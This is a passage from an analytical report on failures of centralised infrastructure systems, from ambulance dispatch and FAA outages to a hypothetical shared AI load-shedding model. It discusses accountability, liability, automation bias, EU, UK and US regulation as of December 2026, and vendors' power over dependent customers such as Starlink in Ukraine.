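Repeat calls can overload a centre quickly. If each call, including a repeat call, has a chance r of leading to another about the same emergency, the total number of calls is 1/(1 − r) times the original. The centre gets 11% more calls at r = 0.1 and twice as many at r = 0.5. The extra calls lengthen delays, which raises r further.

The second failure had a simpler cause. Each time the software sent out a vehicle, it failed to release a small amount of memory, and after about three weeks the computer ran out. The backup did not take over because nobody had properly tested it for this use.

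Poor purchasing and haste explain much of this. The service chose a small software company with no experience of ambulance dispatch, whose bid was far below the next cheapest, and set a timetable the inquiry thought impossible to meet. The Independent reported that managers went ahead although the system was incomplete and had known faults. Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised managers for giving staff too little training and ignoring staff observations, and wanted such systems introduced in stages (Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash*, 1993). Bottomley summarised the inquiry's findings as "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

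Centralisation made the damage worse. Dispatchers who knew one part of London now had to handle all of it, and the system made it harder for them to correct a bad choice. Wrong records in one district could slow the response in another, because everyone shared the same queue. If one division had switched first, the same faults would have delayed ambulances in about a third of the city, and the other two divisions could have kept using paper.

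Still, London was able to keep central dispatch. The government gave the ambulance service a further £14.8 million in 1994–95 (Hansard, 1994), though this paid for more than computers. From 1996 the service introduced a replacement system step by step, involving staff much more than before. Guy Fitzgerald and Nancy Russo describe it as a success in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system* (2005). The later success of a central system in the same city is the best evidence that haste was the main problem in 1992.

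Central dispatch still needs a fallback. A later London Ambulance Service dispatch system failed on New Year's Day 2017, one of the busiest nights of the year. According to its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), the service by then took 1.6 million calls a year and had several layers of contingency plans, many of which relied on help from other ambulance services. That help was available only because those neighbouring services had their own control rooms.

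### Nine fire control centres for England

In 2004 the British government decided to replace the 46 local control rooms of England's fire services with nine regional centres. The project, FiReControl, would have put all nine on one national computer system for taking calls, sending out fire engines and managing incidents. If one centre failed or had too many calls, another could have taken over. The aim was sensible, because a local control room with a handful of staff cannot easily cope with a disaster alone.

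According to the National Audit Office (2011), the government signed the computer contract for FiReControl only in 2007, although it expected to finish the whole project by October 2009. After repeated delays it cancelled the project in December 2010, by which time the forecast cost had risen from £120 million to £635 million. The National Audit Office calculated that at least £469 million would be wasted, about £10 million for each control room the project was supposed to replace. The £469 million includes money the government still had to spend on the new buildings, eight of which stood empty.

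The auditors concluded that the project was flawed from the start because it lacked the support of local fire services. The government tried to impose a national system on them without enough legal power to make them use it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee agreed, and called the project one of the worst failures it had seen in many years (UK Parliament's *Fire Control*).

FiReControl shows that centralising can fail before it begins if the centre depends on local bodies that answer to someone else. It provides no evidence about how well the nine centres would have handled fires, because they never took over. A local purchase can also go badly wrong, but 46 separate purchases would be unlikely to all fail for the same reason. The government later gave fire services about £80 million to improve their own control rooms and work more closely with their neighbours. This pursued part of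 the original aim, since a control room that can take its neighbour's calls provides a backup without a national system.

### The air traffic stop of January 2023

Before a flight, pilots in the United States have to check for hazards such as a closed runway. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, collects notices of these hazards in one national system called NOTAM. A single list lets every pilot and airline work from the same information.

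The system became unreliable on the evening of 10 January 2023. Contract staff had accidentally deleted files while trying to fix the synchronisation between the live database and a backup. Nolen (2023) told senators in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration* that there were three backup databases in two cities, and that switching to one of them did not solve the problem. A backup that automatically copies the live database can also copy its errors.

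Overnight the FAA used a telephone hotline as a fallback, which kept flights departing until daytime traffic overwhelmed it (Fortune (2023)). The agency stopped all departures at about 7:15 a.m. and lifted the order at 9:07. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day and delayed more than 11,000 (Schaper (2023), *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*).

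Staff eventually recovered the deleted files from backup tapes, as Brewer (2023), the US government's chief records officer, noted when he closed an inquiry into the deletion. The FAA then made one backup database lag an hour behind. This gives staff time to notice an error before it reaches the backup, but the backup may lack the latest notices. The agency also began to require that two people be present during maintenance and that a federal employee supervise them.

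The deletion could stop departures nationwide only because airports shared one system. Better working habits might have prevented it, and an airport that kept its own list could have lost files in the same way. The FAA's changes address both the risk of deletion and the risk of a nationwide stop, but they keep the single national list.

### The air traffic stop of November 2026

The FAA's 22 regional centres direct aircraft at high altitude, while other facilities guide them near airports. Control over individual aircraft is therefore spread among many facilities, but these all rely on a communications network run by one contractor, L3Harris, to receive radar data and talk to pilots through remote radio sites.

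On 21 October 2026 an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a project to replace old copper lines with fibre. The device, made by Juniper, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, lets older parts of the network communicate with newer ones. The technician returned on Friday 13 November. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford testified that the technician did not know the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from being configured properly. The technician forced the change through, and a flood of signals spread across the network from a backup copper line.

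The older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which is only 200 to 250 a second. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, described the cause as a "loop of data". A loop can multiply messages very fast. In a simplified example, if the number of messages doubles on each trip round the loop, one message becomes 1,024 after ten trips.

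A similar device in Amarillo, Texas, had worked for about three weeks before it also began flooding the network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the work in El Dorado appeared to trigger the flooding. Officials said L3Harris had installed such devices at least 68 times without trouble (Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026)). As CrowdStrike's failure had shown, past success is weak evidence of safety if the dangerous combination of conditions has never occurred.

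The trouble began around 15:30 Eastern time and affected 17 of the 22 regional centres, at times on both their main and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at 15:54 and allowed them again at 20:15, according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. It was the longest such stop since the September 2001 attacks. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* puts cancellations over three days at more than 18,000, with over 1.5 million passengers affected.

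Central control did its most important job well. One order kept more aircraft from taking off into airspace where radio and radar were unreliable, and the roughly 3,500 already flying landed safely. Controllers still had some working frequencies and radar feeds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, so the event did not test a total loss of both. If each of the 22 centres had decided separately when to stop, some would probably have kept sending aircraft towards centres that could not safely take them.

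The stop covered the whole country partly because officials could not quickly find the source of the overload (Gulf News' *US flights resume after nationwide ground stop*). Faster diagnosis might have made it shorter or smaller. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that it was not until hours after the problem began that an FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado. In 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor also disrupted flights nationwide, and the system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers failed.

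### Who blames whom for the November stop

L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible and the recent change from copper to fibre made this worse. HPE says its device worked as the installer had configured it. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said someone had enabled multicasting, which sends the same data to many recipients, although this job did not need it (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*).

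Cisco, which made the older routers, largely agrees with HPE. Cisco said in a report seen by The Wall Street Journal that L3Harris had put devices with an active broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they belonged nearer its centre. Cisco also said L3Harris was slow to detect the instability. All three companies have a commercial interest in who is blamed.

Bedford emphasised the bad installation and the faulty fibre line, while Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had misconfigured the device (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). Many of these explanations could be true together, since a faulty line, an unnecessary feature and fragile old routers may all have been necessary for the collapse. The main disagreement is about who should have noticed the danger.

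Duffy also said L3Harris would not hand over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since 14 November. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight, which he admitted had fallen short, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). By 5 December no official investigation had established the cause.

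Even so, some of the faults were clearly management mistakes that L3Harris could also have made on a small network. The technician continued an installation that was going wrong on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy said his department had thought that work at such a remote site would have little or no effect on national air traffic.

On a small network, though, they would have disrupted only the flights nearby. The wider failure came from a design that let one remote site overload equipment serving most of the country. Blocking El Dorado and Amarillo stabilised the network, which suggests that an automatic limit on how much data each site could send might have contained the overload. Such a limit would not have required the FAA to break up the network or give up its power to stop flights everywhere.

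Dependence on a single contractor is harder to fix. The FAA has paid L3Harris and its predecessor more than $7 billion for work on the network since 2002. Duffy said the agency might hire another company to monitor it, but that replacing L3Harris could add risk, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. With a second company, the FAA would no longer have to ask L3Harris for evidence of L3Harris's mistakes.

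Duffy has asked Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, nearly twice his earlier request. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reported that Representative Hank Johnson worried at the House hearing that in the rush to modernise "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress". He has a point, since the stop began with an upgrade. But delay is also risky, because the old routers were the ones that failed. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that after the stop the FAA turned off the broadcasting feature on about 60 similar devices and suspended further installations. L3Harris says the change from copper to fibre is a little over 70% complete, so the old and new equipment will have to keep working together for now.

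## Who answers when a shared AI system fails?

Three weeks after the air traffic stop of November 2026, the contractor, the equipment makers and the FAA still disagreed about who should have noticed the danger. Disputes like this are common when one system serves many organisations, because each controls only part of it. Being accountable can mean having to disclose the failure, being able to inspect the system, being able to correct it or having to pay, and a different organisation may be accountable in each sense.

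### One wrong command in three areas

Suppose a vendor sells three neighbouring utilities an AI model for deciding when to shed load. The model runs on the vendor's computers and receives data from all three. At the two larger utilities, an operator has 90 seconds to approve each command. The smallest has too few staff for that, so it lets the model's commands run without approval.

One winter evening a telecoms link drops out for a few seconds. The vendor had updated the model the day before, and the new version treats missing readings as zeros, so it wrongly calculates that several power plants have failed. It sends all three utilities an instruction to shed load at once, and both operators approve. The utilities cut off 350 MW of demand for three hours, although the grid had plenty of power. A patient who depends on an oxygen machine at home ends up in hospital.

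If a shared AI system sends the same wrong command to three utilities within seconds, each utility knows about its own outage and would probably report a local fault. Only the vendor can see that all three received the same command. If the law requires reports only from utilities, the vendor can keep this most important fact to itself. Google's delayed admission about its earthquake alerts in Türkiye shows how long a company may take to explain a failure.

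Each utility can check which command it received, but the vendor holds the records of why the model issued it. A utility can see those records only if its contract or a regulator gives it that right, and even then the vendor may withhold the other two utilities' data.

Only the vendor can repair the model. A utility that discovers an error can switch to a fallback, if it still has one, but it can't switch the model off for neighbouring utilities. Someone, perhaps a regional grid coordinator, needs the authority to warn those utilities or order them to stop using the model.

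### Who pays, and what that does to testing

Cutting off 350 MW for three hours leaves 1,050 megawatt-hours undelivered. If customers lose $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the total loss is $21 million. Software contracts often limit what the vendor owes, commonly to about a year's fees. With a limit of $500,000 per utility, this vendor owes the three utilities at most $1.5 million in total.

Now suppose the vendor could have spent $200,000 to test the update with missing data, which would have cut the chance of such a failure from 5% to 1%. The expected saving for customers is 0.04 × $21 million, or $840,000, so the test is worthwhile. But the vendor's own expected saving is only 0.04 × $1.5 million, or $60,000, so it has no financial reason to run the test unless it stands to lose at least $5 million from a failure.

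A vendor with competitors may have a strong incentive to test its system, because it could lose future contracts after a bad failure. A vendor that customers can't easily replace has less to lose. Concentration can therefore weaken the incentive to test, even though it increases the damage from a missed error.

CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 led to a dispute over liability. Delta Air Lines claimed $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead.

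Removing the limits on vendors' liability altogether would expose insurers to many large claims at once. An insurer can cover 50 utilities whose models fail at different times, because the premiums from all of them pay for the few failures in any year. If all 50 share one model and lose $7 million each on the same evening, the insurer needs $350 million at once. Some vendors might also leave the market, which would concentrate it further. A limit high enough to make testing worthwhile, with public compensation for losses above it, may work better than a low limit or none.

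### Many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also criticised companies that claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for what the programs do.

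In the load-shedding case, an engineer wrote the faulty update and a manager released it without testing for missing data. A telecoms company let the link drop. The utilities' buyers accepted a contract that gave them no right to delay updates, their managers allowed 90 seconds for approval, and two operators approved. Most of these people can truthfully say that the outage would not have happened without somebody else's mistake.

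Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that letting autonomous systems make operational decisions blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. But a program can't pay compensation or lose its licence, so nobody bears whatever share of the blame people assign to it.

The usual remedy is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. If a contract makes the vendor responsible for safe behaviour when data are missing, investigators don't have to decide whether the engineer or the telecoms company was the real cause. This works well for dangers that somebody has thought of, but less well for the unusual combinations of small failures that Perrow described, because nobody will have put them in a contract.

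### The operator who pressed approve

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that this protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where a control panel light showed that a valve had received the command to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but it was still open.

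Part of the difficulty is automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine, which Petrov avoided in 1983. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Some had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

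When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, while students without a computer missed the same problems only 3% of the time. When the computer made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students using it followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

The participants were students in a simulator with nothing serious at stake, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a control room. The same researchers later found that automation bias fell when they told participants they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That is some evidence for holding operators responsible, but these participants had reliable gauges to check. Accountability can only make people look more carefully at information they have.

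The two operators in the load-shedding case could see only the model's own estimates, and they had good reason to approve the command even if they suspected an error. Suppose that shedding load in a real shortage prevents 100 times as much harm as shedding it by mistake causes. Approval is worthwhile if the chance of a real shortage is more than about 1%, by the same rule used for sending a flood alert. To reject the command, the operators would have had to be about 99% sure that it was wrong, within 90 seconds and without an independent reading. Their choice was reasonable, but the log will still record that a person approved the outage.

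More alerts would not necessarily help, because a constant stream of them can overload operators, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out. They recommend letting a system act alone when people are too slow, such as in preventing cascading electrical failures, and requiring human approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits and the system to work within them.

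The paper doesn't test its argument, but it suggests an honest way to handle the 90-second approval. If an operator cannot realistically judge the command in that time, the utility should either provide an independent reading and more time, or let the model act alone within strict limits. The managers who set those limits would then be responsible for them. That is probably fairer than keeping an operator involved mainly to record that a person approved the command.

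Operators can still deserve blame. An operator who has a working frequency meter, several minutes to decide and clear permission to refuse makes a mistake by approving without checking the meter. The officers who doubted NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and 1980 show that people can catch a computer's error when they have separate sensors to check.

### Can one operator be easier to hold to account than fifty?

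Concentration also has an advantage for accountability. A regulator with ten inspectors can assign all of them to a single operator. If there are fifty operators and each inspector can examine one a year, the regulator reaches each operator only once every five years. A single operator also can't blame its neighbours, and correcting a fault once fixes it everywhere.

This advantage depends on the regulator having access to the system's records without the operator's permission. Google's earthquake alerts were centralised too, but the company could choose when to explain why they failed. Outsiders can at least compare fifty operators with one another. If one utility cuts off 10% of its customers during a storm and its neighbours cut off 1%, people will ask why. A national system has no neighbours to compare it with, so outsiders can't see what a better operator would have done.

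The regulator also has to be able to punish the operator without harming the public. It can heavily fine one of fifty utilities or transfer its customers to another company. But if everyone depends on a single vendor, the regulator can't credibly threaten to remove it, because doing so would also cause an outage. A single operator is easier to hold to account when inspectors can see its records, someone else can take over the service, and the law clearly states what it must do. If any of these conditions is missing, fifty operators may be easier to hold to account, even though they take more work to inspect.

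### What the law covers in December 2026

Most binding law governs each operator separately. Finance is the main exception:

| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Each AI system and each operator |
| EU directives on essential and critical entities | Apply through national law | Each operator, with some joint reviews of supply chains |
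| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply | Each manufacturer, for all its customers |
| EU finance rules (DORA) | Apply | Each financial firm, and concentration in critical technology suppliers |
| UK network and information systems rules | Apply | Each operator |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Each operator, and suppliers that many depend on |
| UK critical third parties regime (finance) | Applies | Concentration in the suppliers the Treasury designates |
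| US grid reliability standards | Apply | Each operator |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act partly addresses the problem of many hands by dividing duties between a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both definitions. In the load-shedding case the vendor is the provider and the three utilities are deployers.

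The Act's strictest relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must document these systems, make them robust, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, and the Act mentions automation bias as a danger overseers should know about.

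None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed their start date for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new date is fixed even if the standards are delayed again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

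Systems already in use on that date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. However, those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. A vendor that launched its load-shedding model in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private utilities without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption might not last, because repeated retraining and updates may eventually change the model's design significantly.

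The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown as an example of a high-risk system. That probably covers the load-shedding model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

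However, a system counts as high-risk only if the operator using it has been designated a "critical entity" by its government. If the smallest of the three utilities has no such designation, the rules would not apply to its use of the model, although it is the only one that lets the model act alone. It might still benefit from the rules in practice, because the vendor would probably sell all three utilities the same tested product, but it would have none of a deployer's duties. The number of operators sharing a model also makes no difference, so a model that fifty undesignated utilities rely on would not be high-risk.

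The Commission excludes from the high-risk category a tool that predicts outages and only warns the control room, reasoning that a wrong warning does not create an outage. This is too optimistic, because an operator who trusts a wrong warning may switch load to other lines and cause the overload the warning was supposed to prevent. The Commission does say that a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by adding a human. But its examples are hard to tell apart, since it classifies one anomaly detector that supports grid decisions as high-risk but not another whose findings a person checks.

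The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and lawmakers said this leaves out systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation. A vendor might therefore try to describe its load-shedding model as an efficiency tool. The definition makes this harder by also including components whose failure endangers people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the consequence-based route. The Commission's draft section on infrastructure lists only safety functions, so it is unclear how much this route will matter there.

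AI used only for cybersecurity is also outside the infrastructure category. An AI security product could fail as CrowdStrike's rules did in 2024, stopping computers in hospitals and airports, without having been high-risk under this part of the Act. The Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This gives utilities a reason to keep a backup, but regulators should check that it doesn't share the main system's fault, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

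Reporting also has a gap, because a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a "serious incident" only if it is serious and irreversible. In the hypothetical outage, the utilities restored power after three hours, so it probably wouldn't qualify by itself. The patient's hospital stay might qualify, because serious harm to someone's health is a separate ground for reporting. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision also excludes critical infrastructure, so the customers could not use it to find out why they lost power.

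### Other EU rules on operators and suppliers

Two EU directives govern operators whether or not they use AI. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated operators to assess their risks and report serious disruptions. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, requires a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. NIS2 also requires each operator to manage the risks from its direct suppliers. Fifty utilities could all meet this requirement and still choose the same vendor, because each checks only whether the vendor is safe enough for its own use. NIS2 lets EU bodies and governments assess a critical supply chain together, but these assessments don't limit how many operators may depend on one supplier.

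The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly to the vendor. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to tell national response teams and ENISA about severe security incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This could help with the disclosure problem, since the vendor is the one that can see a shared fault. But standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act, and a modelling error with no attacker may not count as a security incident.

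The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, is the most relevant change for compensation. It treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. The patient could therefore claim from the vendor, whatever liability limit the vendor had agreed with the utilities. A bakery that lost an evening's sales could not use the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not lost income alone.

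### How finance treats a supplier that everyone uses

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, deals with concentration more directly. European regulators designate technology suppliers as critical when much of the financial system depends on them, and assign each a lead overseer. The overseer can demand information from the supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*.

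Individual firms have duties too. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that their contracts with technology suppliers must cover incident notification, audit and inspection, termination, and the ability to move their data elsewhere. If the three utilities had been banks, they would have had a legal basis to demand most of what they lacked when the load-shedding model failed.

Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with outside suppliers (Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*). Only about 10% involved cybersecurity, which suggests that a law limited to attacks would miss most failures. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Without earlier figures for comparison, we can't tell from these whether DORA has made failures rarer.

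Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers may be limited, even though the Dora list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. To inspect premises in Britain, EU regulators need the supplier's consent and no objection from their UK counterparts, and they typically give three to six weeks' notice. That much notice is reasonable for a planned review but much too slow after a failure. Still, electricity and water have no equivalent EU overseer for a supplier that many operators share.

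### Britain's rules and the Bill before Parliament

Britain has a similar regime for finance. The Treasury can designate critical suppliers, which the financial regulators then oversee. For energy, water, transport and health, the current rules date from 2018 and apply to each operator of an essential service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them, but it isn't law yet. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

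The Bill would let regulators designate "critical suppliers" whose disruption could significantly affect the economy or daily life. The UK government gives the example of a company that provides different services to water and energy operators but runs them on the same underlying systems. The water and energy regulators would coordinate its designation. This is the clearest attempt in these infrastructure laws to address common-cause failures across sectors.

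It would also cover companies that can remotely control at least 300 MW of electricity demand from consumer appliances (Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*). If the vendor shed its 350 MW by turning off home car chargers and heat pumps, it would pass this threshold, even if none of the three utility areas reached 300 MW alone. If the utilities disconnected whole districts instead, regulators would have to use the critical supplier power to cover the vendor.

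Under the Bill, organisations would send a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Data centre operators and some digital and managed service providers would then have to tell customers who had probably suffered harm. This notice would reach the other two utilities far too late to stop a three-hour outage, so they would still need a direct way to alert each other or a grid coordinator.

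Many of the changes need further regulations before they take effect, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes. In October the government also said it would look at reporting near misses and at AI risks to essential services, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Near-miss reports would be especially useful for shared models, because an error that one utility catches may also be present at all the others.

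Parliament has been less willing to deal with dependence on foreign technology. In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on it (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). By August, however, ministers were considering a power to ban essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*).

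### Gaps in the US grid standards

NERC writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards apply to companies that own, operate or use the grid, which a software vendor normally does not. A utility must have a plan for managing security risks from its suppliers, but the utility pays any fine for breaking the standards. As under NIS2, the utility assesses these risks one purchase at a time.

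The standards regulate functions and equipment, such as balancing supply with demand and securing control centres, whether or not a utility uses AI, so all three utilities would still have to operate their parts of the grid reliably. But the standards do not set specific tests for an AI model, such as a test of how it behaves when data are missing, or specify who must recheck it after retraining. They also leave most local distribution lines to the states, where oversight of AI is only beginning. New York's order to list every use of AI, for example, dates from September 2026. The 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

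Owens, an energy analyst, argues in an opinion piece that the rules for grid AI "have barely begun to form". He imagines a model that restores power to large warehouses before nursing homes because its designers told it to maximise economic output. He says such problems are already becoming part of grid operations but identifies no real case, so his piece is weak evidence of how common they are. The example does show a limit of liability for defects. The model would be working as its designers intended, so someone would have to answer for the choice of goal.

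Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced general models), according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A specialised load-shedding model would probably not be covered by any of the three unless its vendor had built it on a frontier model.

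Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, and Britain will seek support for it during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Countries have not agreed on a text, so it is not yet clear whether human oversight would include giving an operator the time and information to refuse a command.

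## Who gains power over others by running the system?

Most laws on shared systems deal with accidents or attacks by outsiders, and do much less about an organisation that uses its own system against the people who depend on it. If a bad update disables a utility's load-shedding model, the utility needs a repair, and a backup server helps. But if the vendor switches the model off to win a dispute over fees, a backup server that the vendor also controls is useless, and the utility needs help from another vendor, a court or a government.

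People who lose a service often can't tell whether somebody cut it off on purpose. When Ukrainian troops lost Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in September 2022, they did not know whether to suspect a technical fault or sabotage. A deliberate cut usually affects particular people or places, but a broken ground station can too. The operator holds the best evidence, which is the record of who gave the command.

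### Withdrawing a service, or threatening to

Suppose a city would lose $1 million a day without the software that runs its waterworks, and would need 60 days to install a replacement. The city could justify paying up to $60 million to stop the vendor from withdrawing the software. If staff could run the plant by hand after one day, the city could justify paying only about $1 million. The vendor's threat to withdraw the software also has to be believable, and officials may doubt it because carrying it out would lose the vendor fees and frighten its other customers. Even without a threat, officials who know these figures may avoid decisions the vendor would dislike.

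In 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, openly threatened to decommission a spacecraft that the United States relies on to carry astronauts. He later withdrew the threat. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that NASA lawyers felt they had to consider whether his remark counted as notice to end the contract.

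The same investigation describes an actual withdrawal of service. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer in September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connections, artillery units struggled to aim and, according to a Ukrainian military official, troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook the town. The three people believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance could provoke a nuclear attack, a fear some US officials shared.

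SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not point to any error. Earlier that year Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." Three sources who agree are fairly good evidence that he gave the order, although Reuters could not establish exactly when, or how long the outage lasted. In a better-known case, Musk said that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack, but later conceded that this account was flawed. Soldiers can plan around a refusal more easily than around a sudden cut, but in both cases a company owner could decide whether a military operation went ahead.

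The same power has also helped Ukraine. In early 2026 its defence minister gave Musk evidence that Russia was using Starlink to control long-range drones. SpaceX then limited the service to a list of authorised terminals, which cut off Russian troops. The technical work took about a day, according to UNN's *Musk blocked Starlink terminals for Russian troops*.

A new dispute began on the night of 13 October 2026, when Ukrainian units found that terminals using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, dropped out when they moved too fast. This slowed the drones that relied on them, and SpaceX had given no warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). People with a claim to know have given incompatible accounts of who decided on the limit:

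- Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits, according to America 2.0's *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026).
- Reuters' unnamed sources said the order came from the White House, and one senior official said it did not come from the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).
- The sources in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* said the decision was Musk's.
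- Kyiv says SpaceX cited a technical issue, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

Musk has since said that he restricted only Starlink. On 2 December the limit still applied over occupied territory. President Zelensky said it kept Ukrainian interceptor drones there from catching jet-powered Russian ones. Seven weeks after the limit appeared, the Ukrainian government still did not know whether it had to persuade a company or another government to lift it.

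### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Such sanctions generally prohibit American companies from providing services to the person named. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

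Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both versions could be true, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service. Neither version establishes who disconnected him. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision. When one MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and so Khan was cut off, Milward answered "We did", but added that the ICC switches its own users on and off.

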